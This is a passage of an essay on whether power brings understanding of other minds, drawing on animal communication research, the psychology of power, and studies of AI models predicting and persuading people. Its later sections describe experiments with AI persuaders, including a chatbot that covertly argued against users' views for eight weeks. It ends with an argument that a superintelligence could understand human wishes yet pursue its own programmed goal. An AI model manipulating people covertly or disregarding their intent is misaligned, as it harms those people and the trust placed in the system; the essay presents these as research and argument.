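The visitor might therefore gain a good deal of experiential knowledge by keeping part of a human brain inside its own and connecting the two well enough to remember and compare. Its power would make this possible, but it would still have to choose to do it and be careful with what it learned. After one terrible afternoon in a human body, it might assume that the woman is suffering just as badly, even though she has fasted every year since she was a girl and hardly notices the fast until the last hour.

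## The human record: other species and less powerful people

Humans have been in something like the imaginary visitor's position for thousands of years. We breed other animals, fence them in and ship them around the world, and few of them can do anything about it. If power made other minds easy to understand, we ought to understand animals well by now. But in *Q&A* (2013), the psychologist Drew Rendall says we mostly don't know what other animals are thinking.

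We may be ignorant about an animal because we lack the ability to understand it, even with all the evidence in front of us. We may have the ability but lack access to the evidence. Or we may have both but lack a motive to use them, like people who have never wondered what a fish can do. An observer far more capable than us would usually have more access to evidence too, but not necessarily more interest.

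### Bats, bees and fish

In the 1790s the Italian naturalist Lazzaro Spallanzani found that blinded bats could fly in complete darkness without hitting anything. Louis Jurine of Geneva then plugged bats' ears, and they flew into things. The two men had identified the right organ, but *Neural Processing of Naturalistic Echolocation Signals in Bats* recounts that nobody could detect any sound for the bats to listen to. In 1920 the physiologist Hamilton Hartridge suggested that bats make calls too high for humans to hear and use the echoes to navigate. Testing the idea required an ultrasound detector, which the physicist G. W. Pierce later invented. In 1938 Pierce and Donald Griffin, a student at Harvard, used it to pick up the calls, and within a few years Griffin had shown that bats steer by the echoes.

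That was almost 150 years after Spallanzani's experiments. Most of the delay came from lack of access, since the evidence was outside the range of human hearing. But Hartridge guessed the answer without a detector, so a cleverer Spallanzani might have done so too. There was even an audible clue. *Echolocation in Oilbirds and swiftlets* describes how the explorer Alexander von Humboldt heard oilbirds clicking noisily as they flew around a cave in Venezuela. They were doing what bats do, at a pitch people can hear, and anyone who had put the two observations together might have brought the discovery forward by about 135 years. Few people were trying, because naturalists had largely ignored Spallanzani and Jurine's work. (The discovery explained how bats navigate, though not what it is like, which was Nagel's question.)

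The Austrian zoologist Karl von Frisch could watch honeybees dance, but he misread the dances for about two decades. In the early 1920s he described two dances that bees perform when they return to the hive with food, a round dance and a waggle dance. He concluded that the round dance meant nectar and the waggle dance meant pollen. This fitted everything he had seen, because he had put his dishes of sugar water close to the hive, while the bees carrying pollen had come from farther away. In 1944 he moved the dishes farther from the hive, and bees that had collected sugar water started to waggle, which showed that the difference between the dances was the distance to the food. He soon found that the waggle dance also gives the direction, because the angle between the waggling run and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun.

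Von Frisch had believed the wrong theory for 20 years, and he could have watched the same set-up for another 20 without discovering his mistake. The right theory showed that a human could read the dance, but not that bees do, and in the 1960s the biologist Adrian Wenner argued that bees find the food by smell. In 1975 James Gould arranged a lamp in the hive so that the dancers ignored it while the bees following them took it for the sun. The followers flew off in the direction that this mistake predicted. In 2005 Joseph Riley and colleagues attached tiny radar tags to bees that had followed a dance, and carried some of them a couple of hundred metres from the hive before releasing them. Those bees flew the distance and direction that would have been right from the hive, and so arrived at the wrong place. This is about as good as evidence gets that an animal's signal has meaning, and it came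 some 60 years after von Frisch decoded the dance.

Anyone can keep a fish in a tank, so access isn't the main difficulty here either. In 2003 Lynne Sneddon and colleagues reported that trout have nerve endings that respond to damaging heat, pressure and chemicals. When the researchers injected acid into the trout's lips, the fish rocked from side to side, rubbed their mouths on the gravel, and took about three hours to start eating again, roughly twice as long as fish injected with salt water. In later experiments, zebrafish injected with acid moved from a tank they normally preferred to a bare one with painkiller in the water.

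The zebrafish result is hard to explain as a reflex, because the fish gave something up. Some scientists still doubt that fish feel pain. James Rose argued in 2002, and Brian Key in 2016, that conscious pain requires a neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, which fish lack. Their critics reply that other structures might do the same job, as they seem to for many abilities in birds, which also lack a neocortex. Both sides agree about most of what fish do but disagree about what it shows. No theory of consciousness is good enough to settle the matter, so this is the clearest case in the human record of a lack of ability to understand other minds. But the dispute is about what fish experience, and people can predict that a trout injected with acid will stop eating without resolving it.

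### Sperm whales

Sperm whales are harder to observe than trout but have received much more attention. They communicate with short patterns of clicks called codas, and clans have their own dialects. Project CETI, a non-profit organisation, collects data with hydrophones, drones and suction-cup tags, and uses AI to look for patterns in their clicks.

In 2024 Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues analysed 8,719 codas and proposed that whales build them from a "phonetic alphabet" of four features. Rhythm is the pattern of gaps between clicks, tempo is the coda's total duration, rubato is a gradual change in that duration from one coda to the next, and ornamentation is an extra click. This structure means that codas could carry many different messages, but it doesn't prove that they do, because music also allows a vast number of combinations without conveying facts such as where to find food.

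Cordivari (2026), in *Calibrating exchange-level claims about sperm whale codas against surrogates*, tested parts of the proposal by comparing the recordings with scrambled versions in which no whale's timing could depend on another's. Rubato, a smooth drift in the length of codas, held up. The evidence that extra clicks mark the beginning or end of a sequence did not, because it depended on how long a silence had to be to count as a break. Neighbouring codas from different whales tended to be fast or slow together, but the same correlation appeared in the scrambled recordings, so it does not show that whales match each other's tempo.

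The comparison also counts against the idea that whales converse by taking turns. In the real recordings, 25.4 per cent of neighbouring codas overlapped, compared with about 16 per cent in the scrambled ones. A whale started within two seconds of another one finishing in 13.6 per cent of cases, when chance would give about 23 per cent. (Both results assume that the whales were within roughly 750 metres of each other on average, since sound takes time to travel.)

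This fits the view of Luke Rendell, a biologist who has studied sperm whales for almost three decades. In *Could AI Help Humanity Understand Whales?*, Hulick (2025) reports a talk in which Rendell said that the way whales click over one another is more like singing in a chorus than talking. Codas might help a group of whales bond, as music and dancing do for us. If so, a translator would be looking for something that isn't there. Rendell also pointed out that none of the AI research had revealed what the clicks mean to the whales.

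Researchers have since found more structure in codas. An AI model trained to imitate them gave linguists the idea that the frequencies within each click might matter as well as the timing. In *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025) examined 1,214 codas and found two types. One has a single band of resonance below 10 kHz and the other has two. Different resonances also distinguish "ah" from "ee" in human speech. A coda rarely mixes the two types, which suggests that whales control them. Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues (2026), in *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*, showed that these "vowels" also follow patterns like those in human languages. For example, one type tends to last longer than the other, and according to ScienceAlert's *Scientists Found Human Speech-Like Patterns in Sperm Whale Clicks*, neighbouring sounds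 can influence each other.

The names suggest more than the findings justify. Human vowels distinguish one word from another, but nobody has shown that a coda refers to anything, as the 2025 paper acknowledges. (Codas do have a social meaning, because they signal which clan a whale belongs to.) The whales also may not notice some of the patterns that researchers find, since a computer can detect differences between signals whether or not any whale can hear them. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) stresses that a subtle difference between two signals is useless if the listener can't tell them apart.

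Some models predict codas and behaviour as well as describing structure. *WhaleLM* describes language models trained on codas and behaviour instead of text. Up to eight previous codas helped to predict the next one, and the models identified with high accuracy what the whales were doing and what they would do next. This is a real achievement, but like the predictions of Nozick's Martians, it doesn't require understanding. Codas could predict a dive whether the whales are agreeing to dive or just click differently when they are about to, as party guests get fidgety before they leave. Similarly, Bassi (2026) reports in *Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near* that whales shorten the gaps between clicks and use one pattern more than another when vessels are nearby. This connects codas to a situation but doesn't show whether they are about the ships.

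Even telling sperm whales apart by their codas is hard. *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026) notes that how well a coda identifies the caller depends on the type of coda and the whales being compared. One common pattern didn't reliably distinguish members of the same family unit. The paper's new model handles rhythm and frequency separately in the hope of learning more from each. What codas encode is still an open question.

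### Asking the animals

AI models can also apply what they have learned from human speech to animal calls. This is useful for rare species, which seldom have many labelled recordings. *Neural Representations, Natural Connections* (2026) compares models trained on speech with others trained on animal sounds or general audio, using calls from rock hyraxes, zebra finches, little owls and infant marmosets. The models have to identify which animal is calling and the type of call. But people decided what the types were, so even a perfect score would show only that a model had learned our labels.

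*The Double Contingency Problem* (2025) suggests that such models may hide what the sounds mean. A call gets its meaning from an animal's relationships, memories and surroundings, and a model that processes sounds by its own methods may leave those out. This is a good reason to distrust an untested translation, but researchers have to test a translation on the animals to find out whether it is wrong.

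Julie Elie at the University of California, Berkeley has done so with zebra finches. She recorded their calls and what the birds were doing before and after each one, then sorted the calls into 11 types, such as alarm, hunger and distress. According to Sanders, writing for the university, she then tested whether the finches distinguished the same types. Birds listened to a random series of several hundred calls, drawn from about 8,000 made by more than 30 birds. One type of call earned them seeds if they waited until it had finished. They soon learned to peck a button to skip calls of other types, which showed that they could recognise the rewarded type no matter which bird was calling.

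The finches' mistakes were more informative. They sometimes mixed up the soft "tet" they use to keep in touch with birds close by and the loud honk or whistle they use to reach birds they can't see, though the two sound very different. They seldom confused the "tet" with a short alarm call that sounds much like it. Elie concludes that the birds have a mental representation of what the calls mean, because a bird that went only by sound would have made the opposite mistakes.

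The finches clearly sort calls by more than sound, and this is the best evidence from recent research that an animal shares the categories we have given its calls. It is less clear what the representation contains. A finch might group the two contact calls because both make it think of a companion, or because it has learned to answer both in the same way. Some of the confusions are also weaker evidence than others. The birds sometimes mistook aggressive calls for distress calls, but Elie's algorithm also had trouble separating those two by sound, so the mistake might be explained by how similar they sound (Cameron, 2026, *Will humans one day talk to animals?*).

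The work took many years, even though zebra finches are talkative, have a small repertoire and live happily in a laboratory. Elie had followed wild flocks in Australia before she moved to Berkeley, where she studied the birds for about 15 years. Machine learning helped her sort the recordings, but she told Cameron that sound isn't enough without information about what the animal is doing.

Her research won the 2026 Coller Dolittle Prize, a $100,000 award for progress towards two-way communication with animals. The 2025 prize went to a team led by Laela Sayigh, who used recordings collected over five decades of studying dolphins near Sarasota, Florida. When the team played one type of whistle to wild dolphins, the dolphins tended to swim away, as if it were an alarm. Another type occurs in unfamiliar situations and may be something like a question, though this is still mostly a guess from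 context.

According to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2025), the organisers also offer a grand prize to anyone who can communicate with an animal without it noticing that it is dealing with a human. In Tel Aviv University's *Do Zebra Finches Understand Meaning?* (2026), the founder, Jeremy Coller, says that this goal remains out of reach, but he is convinced that AI will help decode animal communication by 2030. AI will find patterns faster, but the strongest results about bees, finches and dolphins came from experiments in which the animals' behaviour could prove the researchers wrong, and those experiments can only go as fast as the animals respond.

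### Power among people

Humans have more power than finches, but they also have very different brains, ears and lives. To see what power does by itself, we can look at people who have power over other people, since both groups belong to the same species and often speak the same language.

In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, Galinsky and co-authors (2006) asked some people to remember a time when they had power over somebody, and others a time when somebody had power over them. They then asked everyone to draw a capital E on their own forehead. You can draw the E so that it looks right either to you or to someone facing you. Of those who had remembered having power, 33 per cent drew it to look right to themselves, compared with 12 per cent of the others. In further experiments, people who felt powerful were worse at allowing for others not knowing what they knew. They also made more mistakes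 than a control group when identifying emotions from faces.

The forehead experiment had only 57 participants, so the difference depends on a handful of people. In 2016 Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated it with more than 2,000 students as part of Many Labs 3, a large replication project, and found essentially no effect. That doesn't refute the other experiments, but it is a good reason not to rely much on the most famous one.

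In 2009, however, Marianne Schmid Mast, Klaus Jonas and Judith Hall found that people with high power were better at reading others than people with low power, partly because they felt respected and proud. The result held in all four of their studies, which had 463 participants in total. Some of the studies gave people a powerful or powerless role, and others got them to think about power. In the last study, people told to identify with an empathic style of leadership did better than people with the same amount of power who were told to identify with an egoistic one.

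In 2015 Hall, Schmid Mast and Ioana Latu combined about a hundred studies of social position and accuracy in reading other people. They defined social position broadly, including dominance, rank and social class. People in higher positions were slightly more accurate on average, though the results varied a lot. A difference that small would be surprising if power either gave people great insight or blinded them. But most of the tests were short, and many used photographs or recordings of strangers. They measure how well people can read others when an experimenter asks them to, not how often bosses try to.

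### Graeber and the work of understanding

The anthropologist David Graeber argues in *Dead zones of the imagination* (2012) that getting on with other people takes constant effort to imagine their point of view, which he calls interpretive labour. He says that when one side can fall back on force, it usually doesn't make this effort, and the weaker side does most of the work. Servants, for example, know much more about the families they work for than the families know about them. In another of his examples, something goes wrong in a restaurant kitchen, and the boss shouts at the new employee and leaves the staff to work out what happened.

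Graeber's explanation is that violence may be the only way to influence what someone does, with fairly predictable results, without knowing anything about them. To persuade someone, you need some idea of what they want and who they think you are, but to stop them from crossing a line, you may only need to make it clear that you will shoot. The farmer's fence works the same way, and the hunters who wiped out the sea cow didn't need to understand their prey either. Graeber makes an exception for equals, such as opposing generals, who have every reason to try to understand each other because neither can rely on winning by force alone.

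If Graeber is right, power removes a motive for understanding other people. He also describes how it can cut off access to information about them. Political scientists have observed that the more repressive a government is, the less reason people have to tell it anything, so harsh regimes have to rely on spies. Graeber met the same reluctance in rural Madagascar. He found precise archival figures for the land and cattle each family had owned in the nineteenth century, but he couldn't get the same figures for the present. People assumed that an outsider from the capital would want this information, so it was what they were least willing to tell him.

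Most of Graeber's evidence is anecdotal, and some of it would be easy to match with counterexamples. He writes that empires other than the Mongols' have had little interest in the customs of the people they rule. But the British government of India began an ethnographic survey in 1901 and published thick volumes on castes and tribes. One of Graeber's own cases supports both sides. In the 1930s the British authorities in Sudan, who had bombed the Nuer people and badly misunderstood their politics, asked the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard to study them. The authorities had managed for years without understanding the Nuer, as Graeber's argument predicts, but they eventually wanted to know more, and they had the means to send somebody.

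The experiments give his argument only partial support. If constant practice made subordinates better at reading people, they should do better on tests of accuracy, and on average they don't. Experiments by the psychologist Sara Snodgrass come closer to the relationships he had in mind, because her participants worked in pairs, with one as the leader. The followers were better at sensing how the leader felt about them, while the leaders were better at sensing how the followers felt about themselves. Her later work suggested that the followers' advantage came less from skill than from the leaders showing their feelings about the followers more openly.

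That would explain Graeber's servants without assuming they have any special talent. They see the family at breakfast, overhear its quarrels and can lose their jobs if they misjudge its moods, while the family mostly sees them in uniform, being polite. The servants have better access and a stronger motive, but the family might do just as well on a test with photographs. Graeber could therefore be right that servants do more of the work of understanding, even if power has almost no effect on anyone's ability to do it.

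### More capable observers

A superintelligence would have an easier time with many of the things that held humans back. It might have guessed from Spallanzani's results that bats make sounds humans can't hear, and it could probably have built a detector within days. It could watch every sperm whale in the Caribbean at once. It might even find the theory of consciousness needed to settle the dispute about fish, though BonJour's argument would apply to it as well.

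We would also be easier to understand than whales in one important way, because we have written billions of pages about what we want and why, and could answer an observer's questions if we shared a language. But we share much of our biology with whales and finches, and we constantly rely on that similarity when we guess that a call expresses distress. A visitor from another star would have no shared biology to rely on.

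The time humans took is a poor guide to how long a better observer would need. For most of the 150 years between Spallanzani and Griffin, hardly anybody was working on bats. Some steps, though, can't go much faster however clever the observer is. Von Frisch had to move the dishes and wait for the bees, and Elie had to wait for her finches to peck. A more powerful observer could run thousands of such experiments at once, but it would still have to think of the right one, which von Frisch failed to do for 20 years.

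The psychological findings apply poorly to machines and aliens. Even if remembering a moment of power makes a student slightly more or less attentive, we have no reason to expect the same reaction in them. Graeber's argument about force applies much better because it doesn't depend on human psychology. An observer that can get what it wants from us without understanding us has less need to understand us, and that need shrinks as its power grows. But understanding us might also become so easy that the observer needs hardly any motive to do it. A museum can photograph every beetle in its drawers because each photograph takes so little effort, and an observer with plenty of spare computing power might study us for the same reason.

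But motive affects which questions an observer asks, as well as whether it asks any. Luke Rendell rejects the idea that we need to talk to whales to find out how to help them. He says we already know they would ask us to stop killing them, stop polluting the sea and be quiet for a while. These most urgent wishes were never hard to work out, but ships' captains have had no reason to ask what whales mean to each other.

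An observer's power can also spoil the evidence it collects. Whales click differently when ships are near, and the villagers in Madagascar kept quiet about their cattle. Better instruments would help an observer that could watch us secretly, but one that arrived openly and gave orders would mostly learn how people behave in front of something that can destroy them.

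## AI systems: how well they model people now

Today's most capable AI systems learned from the enormous written account humans have left of themselves, a kind of record that biologists studying whales don't have. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. Its developers usually then train it further to follow instructions.

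AI systems are a useful test of whether power makes other minds easy to understand, because they are highly capable and built very differently from us. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) contrasts animals, which have drives such as hunger and curiosity, with language models, which are passive. A language model does not eat, but if someone showed it the fasting woman sitting beside her bread, it would probably suggest within seconds that she was keeping a religious fast.

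The model could do this because it has read about fasting, which an alien visitor would not have done. It also got its abilities by learning to predict what people write. So even if the most powerful models turn out to understand us best, that may be because they became powerful by modelling people. An alien civilisation would have become powerful in some other way and might find us much harder to understand.

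We can't learn much about recognition from today's models, because they learned from text full of words like "think" and "want" and never had to discover that humans have minds. A model's vivid description of hunger is also no evidence of experiential knowledge, since the model could have learned it from people who have been hungry. Most existing tests concern prediction, and a few concern interpretation.

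### Choices in psychology experiments

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to build a single model that could predict people's choices in any psychology experiment that can be described in words. They took Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and trained it further on over 10 million choices made by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. In a typical task, the participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and must learn which one pays better.

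The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. For each choice, Centaur used the instructions and everything the participant had done so far to assign each option a probability. It typically gave about 64 per cent to the option the person chose. Llama without the extra training gave about 56 per cent, and the specialised models psychologists had designed for particular tasks gave about 57 per cent. (These figures convert the paper's average log-likelihoods into probabilities.) Centaur outperformed the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. It also outperformed them when the story around a familiar task changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and in a task with three slot machines, a number its training had not included.

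One model can replace a collection of specialised ones, which is impressive, though the improvement is modest. Nobody knows how much of the remaining uncertainty any observer could remove, since people may choose partly at random.

One of the experiments asked people to predict the moves of either a human or an artificial player in simple economic games. Centaur correctly predicted the human players' moves 64 per cent of the time, but the artificial player's only 35 per cent of the time. The original participants had shown the same pattern, so this result was a success for a model meant to imitate people. The result also makes Centaur a poor stand-in for an alien observer, because the model has inherited our difficulty in predicting minds that aren't human.

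Binz and colleagues see Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind. They found its internal activity predicted people's brain scans better than Llama's did, which suggests it may process some things as people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether a model that reproduces human behaviour must share the mechanisms behind it. Some of Centaur's behaviour is plainly not human. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits, while most people manage about seven.

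In another test, Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for several tasks with an instruction to always press J. Anyone who understood it would have pressed J, but Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. It had apparently learned to continue patterns in people's choices without tracking what they were trying to do.

### Simulating particular people

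Predicting the next move in a slot-machine task is easier than predicting what a particular person thinks about religion or the police. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, including the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about Americans' attitudes and circumstances. In the latest version of the study, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, information about each person that left out their answers to 150 General Social Survey questions, then asked it to answer those questions as that person would.

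| Basis for the prediction | Answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Age, sex, race and other demographics | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Given only people's demographics, the model predicted their answers about as well as it would have by always giving the most popular answer. Adding the interview and the other survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between that accuracy and how consistently people repeated their own answers.

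An observer can predict people's answers more accurately than people match their own earlier answers. Suppose a woman would answer "yes" to some question nine times out of ten. Two of her answers will match only 82 per cent of the time, because either one might be the exception, but an observer that always predicted "yes" would be right 90 per cent of the time. A better observer than Claude could therefore do better than the last row of the table.

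The model needed surprisingly little material. When the researchers removed a random 80 per cent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. The full interviews contained the answers to about one question in ten, and clues from which the model could infer the answers to about four in ten. For example, somebody who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. This is good evidence that understanding can take little effort for an observer that already knows what students and supervisors are. A visitor without that background might learn almost nothing from the same remark.

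The interviews did not improve predictions of how participants played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to give to a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions were off by an average of 0.29 with the interviews and surveys, and 0.27 with demographics alone. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28. The simulated players stayed closer than the real ones to the choices that would earn them the most. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without revealing how they act on them when money is at stake. An observer that inferred our values only from what we write might also mispredict how we act on them.

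An earlier study, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), found much weaker results with digital twins, which are models that imitate a real person using that person's data. Its twins came from a dataset of 2,058 Americans who had each answered about 500 questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the twins were about 72 per cent accurate on questions held back from that dataset, or 88 per cent of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and online misinformation, and compared the answers of 1,784 people with those of their twins on 164 measures.

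The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, where 1 would be a perfect match. Random answers scored 0.629, and the same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person. With demographics alone it scored 0.746, so the person's answers to hundreds of other questions added almost nothing to accuracy. Those answers helped more in predicting which people would give higher answers than others, but the correlation between people and their twins was only 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone.

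The twins' average answer typically missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, even though group averages should be easier to predict than individuals. Peng and colleagues estimate that asking ten people would predict the human average roughly as well. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 measures, and were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they were meant to copy.

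One of the 19 studies shows how much the twins relied on existing records of human behavior. It tested the default effect, which is people's tendency to stick with an option selected for them in advance. The twins showed a strong default effect in a famous experiment but none in a new one. The base model's training data probably included descriptions of the famous experiment, but the model failed to predict that people would behave the same way in an unfamiliar setting.

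The two studies used different models, but this may not explain why their results differ. Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, from 2025, and got no improvement from newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro. The questions probably mattered more. The General Social Survey asks about family, work and religion, which people talk about when they tell their life stories, while many of Peng and colleagues' questions put people in situations they had never described. In Park and colleagues' study, the best simulations agreed with the person they simulated 73 per cent of the time and with an anonymous simulation 64 per cent of the time, so they had learned something about individuals. It seems that current AI can predict a particular person fairly well on subjects close to what that person has already told it, and much less well on other subjects.

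### Whether more capable models predict people better

More capable AI models are, on the whole, better models of people, as we would expect if power brought understanding. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets. A model that treated every answer as equally popular would score 0, and one that got every percentage right would score 100. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. Giving models more time to reason did not help, perhaps because reasoning cannot supply missing facts about the people.

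Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, compared 85 models trained on the same collection of web text with amounts of computation that differed by up to a hundredfold. More computation improved predictions of people's opinions in 17 countries and regions, their choices in the experiments used to train Centaur, and Americans' 2019 answers to a survey that some had been filling in since 1986.

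The improvement was uneven. Ziems and colleagues expect scale alone to help little with at least a third of the psychology experiments, including some about how people respond to risk. In one slot-machine task, where the payoffs of different options were related, extra computation made no difference. Forecasts of people's lives improved slowly. The best of the larger models they tested got 65 per cent of the 2019 answers right, and they estimate that another five points would require more than 1,000 times as much computation.

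They also found that the link between a model's general ability and how well it predicts people's opinions is stronger for some populations than others. Differences in general ability explained 60 per cent of the variation in how well models predicted Canadians' opinions, but only 6 per cent for Pakistanis. The link tended to be stronger for places whose cities appeared more often in a sample of web text. An observer that learns about humans from the web will therefore learn most about the people who write most of it, and greater general ability may not correct the imbalance.

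More capable models can even do worse. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) compared 12 models on 30 tests of how ordinary people think and act about online security. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, scored highest at 63.6, and the much larger GPT-4.1 scored lowest at 50.4. Smaller models often beat larger ones. One possible reason is that the larger models have learned too much. To imitate somebody choosing a bad password, a model has to avoid using what it has learned about good ones. Similarly, Peng and colleagues found that their twins tended to give perfect answers to factual questions that people got wrong.

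A model that imitates people badly may still be able to predict them well, just as an adult who can't convincingly play a child may still know what children believe. Hu and colleagues compared asking a model what percentage of people would choose each option with measuring how likely the model itself was to choose it. For models trained to follow instructions, asking for percentages worked much better. Tests that rely on role-play may therefore underestimate how well these models can predict people.

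### Reasoning about beliefs

Psychologists often test whether a child can interpret other people by telling a story in which somebody is mistaken. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". A child who understands false beliefs will say that Sam expects chocolate. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that GPT-3.5 could answer this correctly, but that it gave the same answer when he made the bag transparent. It seemed to rely on how such stories usually go rather than on what Sam could see.

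Later models did better even when researchers guarded against this shortcut. Michal Kosinski wrote 40 false-belief tasks and counted a task as solved only if the model answered 16 questions correctly, including some about versions where the character knew the truth. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about the level of a six-year-old. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 matched or beat them at recognising false beliefs and hints. It was worse than people at spotting faux pas, apparently because it tended not to commit to the most likely explanation.

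A model can correctly identify what someone believes and still mispredict what they will do. In a story by Yuling Gu and colleagues, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till. The crisps inside are mouldy. Most models could say that Mary didn't know about the mould, but many of them then predicted that she would report it instead of paying. They had interpreted Mary correctly but failed to use the interpretation, which is the opposite of Centaur's weakness.

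All these models are several generations old, and current ones may pass all these tests. More recent work has tested whether models still do well when a question changes slightly, though not with questions about beliefs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. One example is how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but only about 86 per cent when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants.

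Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so models make such mistakes less often in ordinary use than on the exam. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Yet in the same period, AI helped make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics about how fluids flow. An observer can evidently be superhuman at one task and unreliable at another that any child could do. An observer that is right about someone 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will be right four times in a row only 89 per cent of the time. Even a small error rate would therefore matter to an observer trying to lead a person through many steps to an outcome it had chosen.

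### Persuasion

Graeber argued that you need some idea of what people want before you can persuade them, so skill at persuasion might seem good evidence of understanding. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it. The debaters moved these ratings by about 8 points and the AI by about 13, compared with a chat about something else.

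The AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. After each conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised about 7p more per person and the AI raised about 21p more.

The AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to have come mostly from the amount of information it provided. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

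A persuader that gives everyone the same 37 claims needs to know a lot about the subject but very little about the listener. Tailoring the message to the listener may add something, but the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Hackenburg's team in which tailoring had only small effects, and a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues in which messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. Graeber's point may hold for human persuaders, who can say only a little and have to choose it carefully, but a persuader that can keep producing arguments has less need to know its audience.

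People's impressions are not a reliable guide to whether the AI understood them. They felt less understood when the researchers made the AI write short, slow messages, even though it was still an AI arguing for the same positions, so some of the feeling must have come from how much it wrote.

Most of the opinion change also wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that nobody has found evidence of such powerful persuasion outside experiments, even though every political campaign can now use the technology.

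An experiment closer to ordinary life found a much smaller effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. The secret arguments shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

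The secret persuader may have understood people just as well. It had eight weeks with them, but it could argue only when they mentioned the policy, and most people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The open persuader had their attention for a whole conversation on the subject. An observer's influence therefore depends heavily on whether we are listening, so the size of its effect is a poor measure of how well it knows us.

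## Concern: whether understanding leads to care

How well a powerful observer would understand us matters mainly because of what it might do to us, and understanding us doesn't guarantee that it would treat us well. People often assume that it does without noticing the assumption. The people who understand us best are usually friends and relatives, who also tend to treat us well, but they took the trouble to understand us because they already cared. A con artist may understand a lonely widow better than her children do and use what he knows to empty her bank account.

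### Knowing and wanting

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, described this gap in a 2013 essay about a genie that, in his phrase, knows but doesn't care. He imagines asking a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ending up in a heap of ashes. A superintelligence would be smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody built this one to hate him. Bensinger points out that this could still happen because the machine may have no interest in what he meant.

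A person's desires are facts about the world, and an observer can store them in its world model like any other fact. How it uses them depends on its own goals. Suppose the visitor knows that the woman wants to keep her fast until sunset. If it wanted to help her, it could keep bread out of her sight. If it wanted her to fail, it could use the same knowledge to offer her warm bread when she was most likely to give in. If it only wanted the land her house stands on, it might not use the knowledge at all.

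Humans have learned something similar about their own origins. MIRI's 2017 research agenda points out that people who find out why evolution made sex pleasurable don't then decide that contraception is wrong. (Evolution doesn't literally intend anything, so the comparison is loose.)

Bensinger objects to the obvious remedy of telling the machine to work out what we mean once it is clever enough, and then to make that its goal. The objection is that programmers have to put this instruction into an early version that can't yet understand it, so they must spell out what counts as following it. If they get this slightly wrong, the mature machine may understand their mistake perfectly and have no reason to correct it, because its decisions still come from the goal they gave it.

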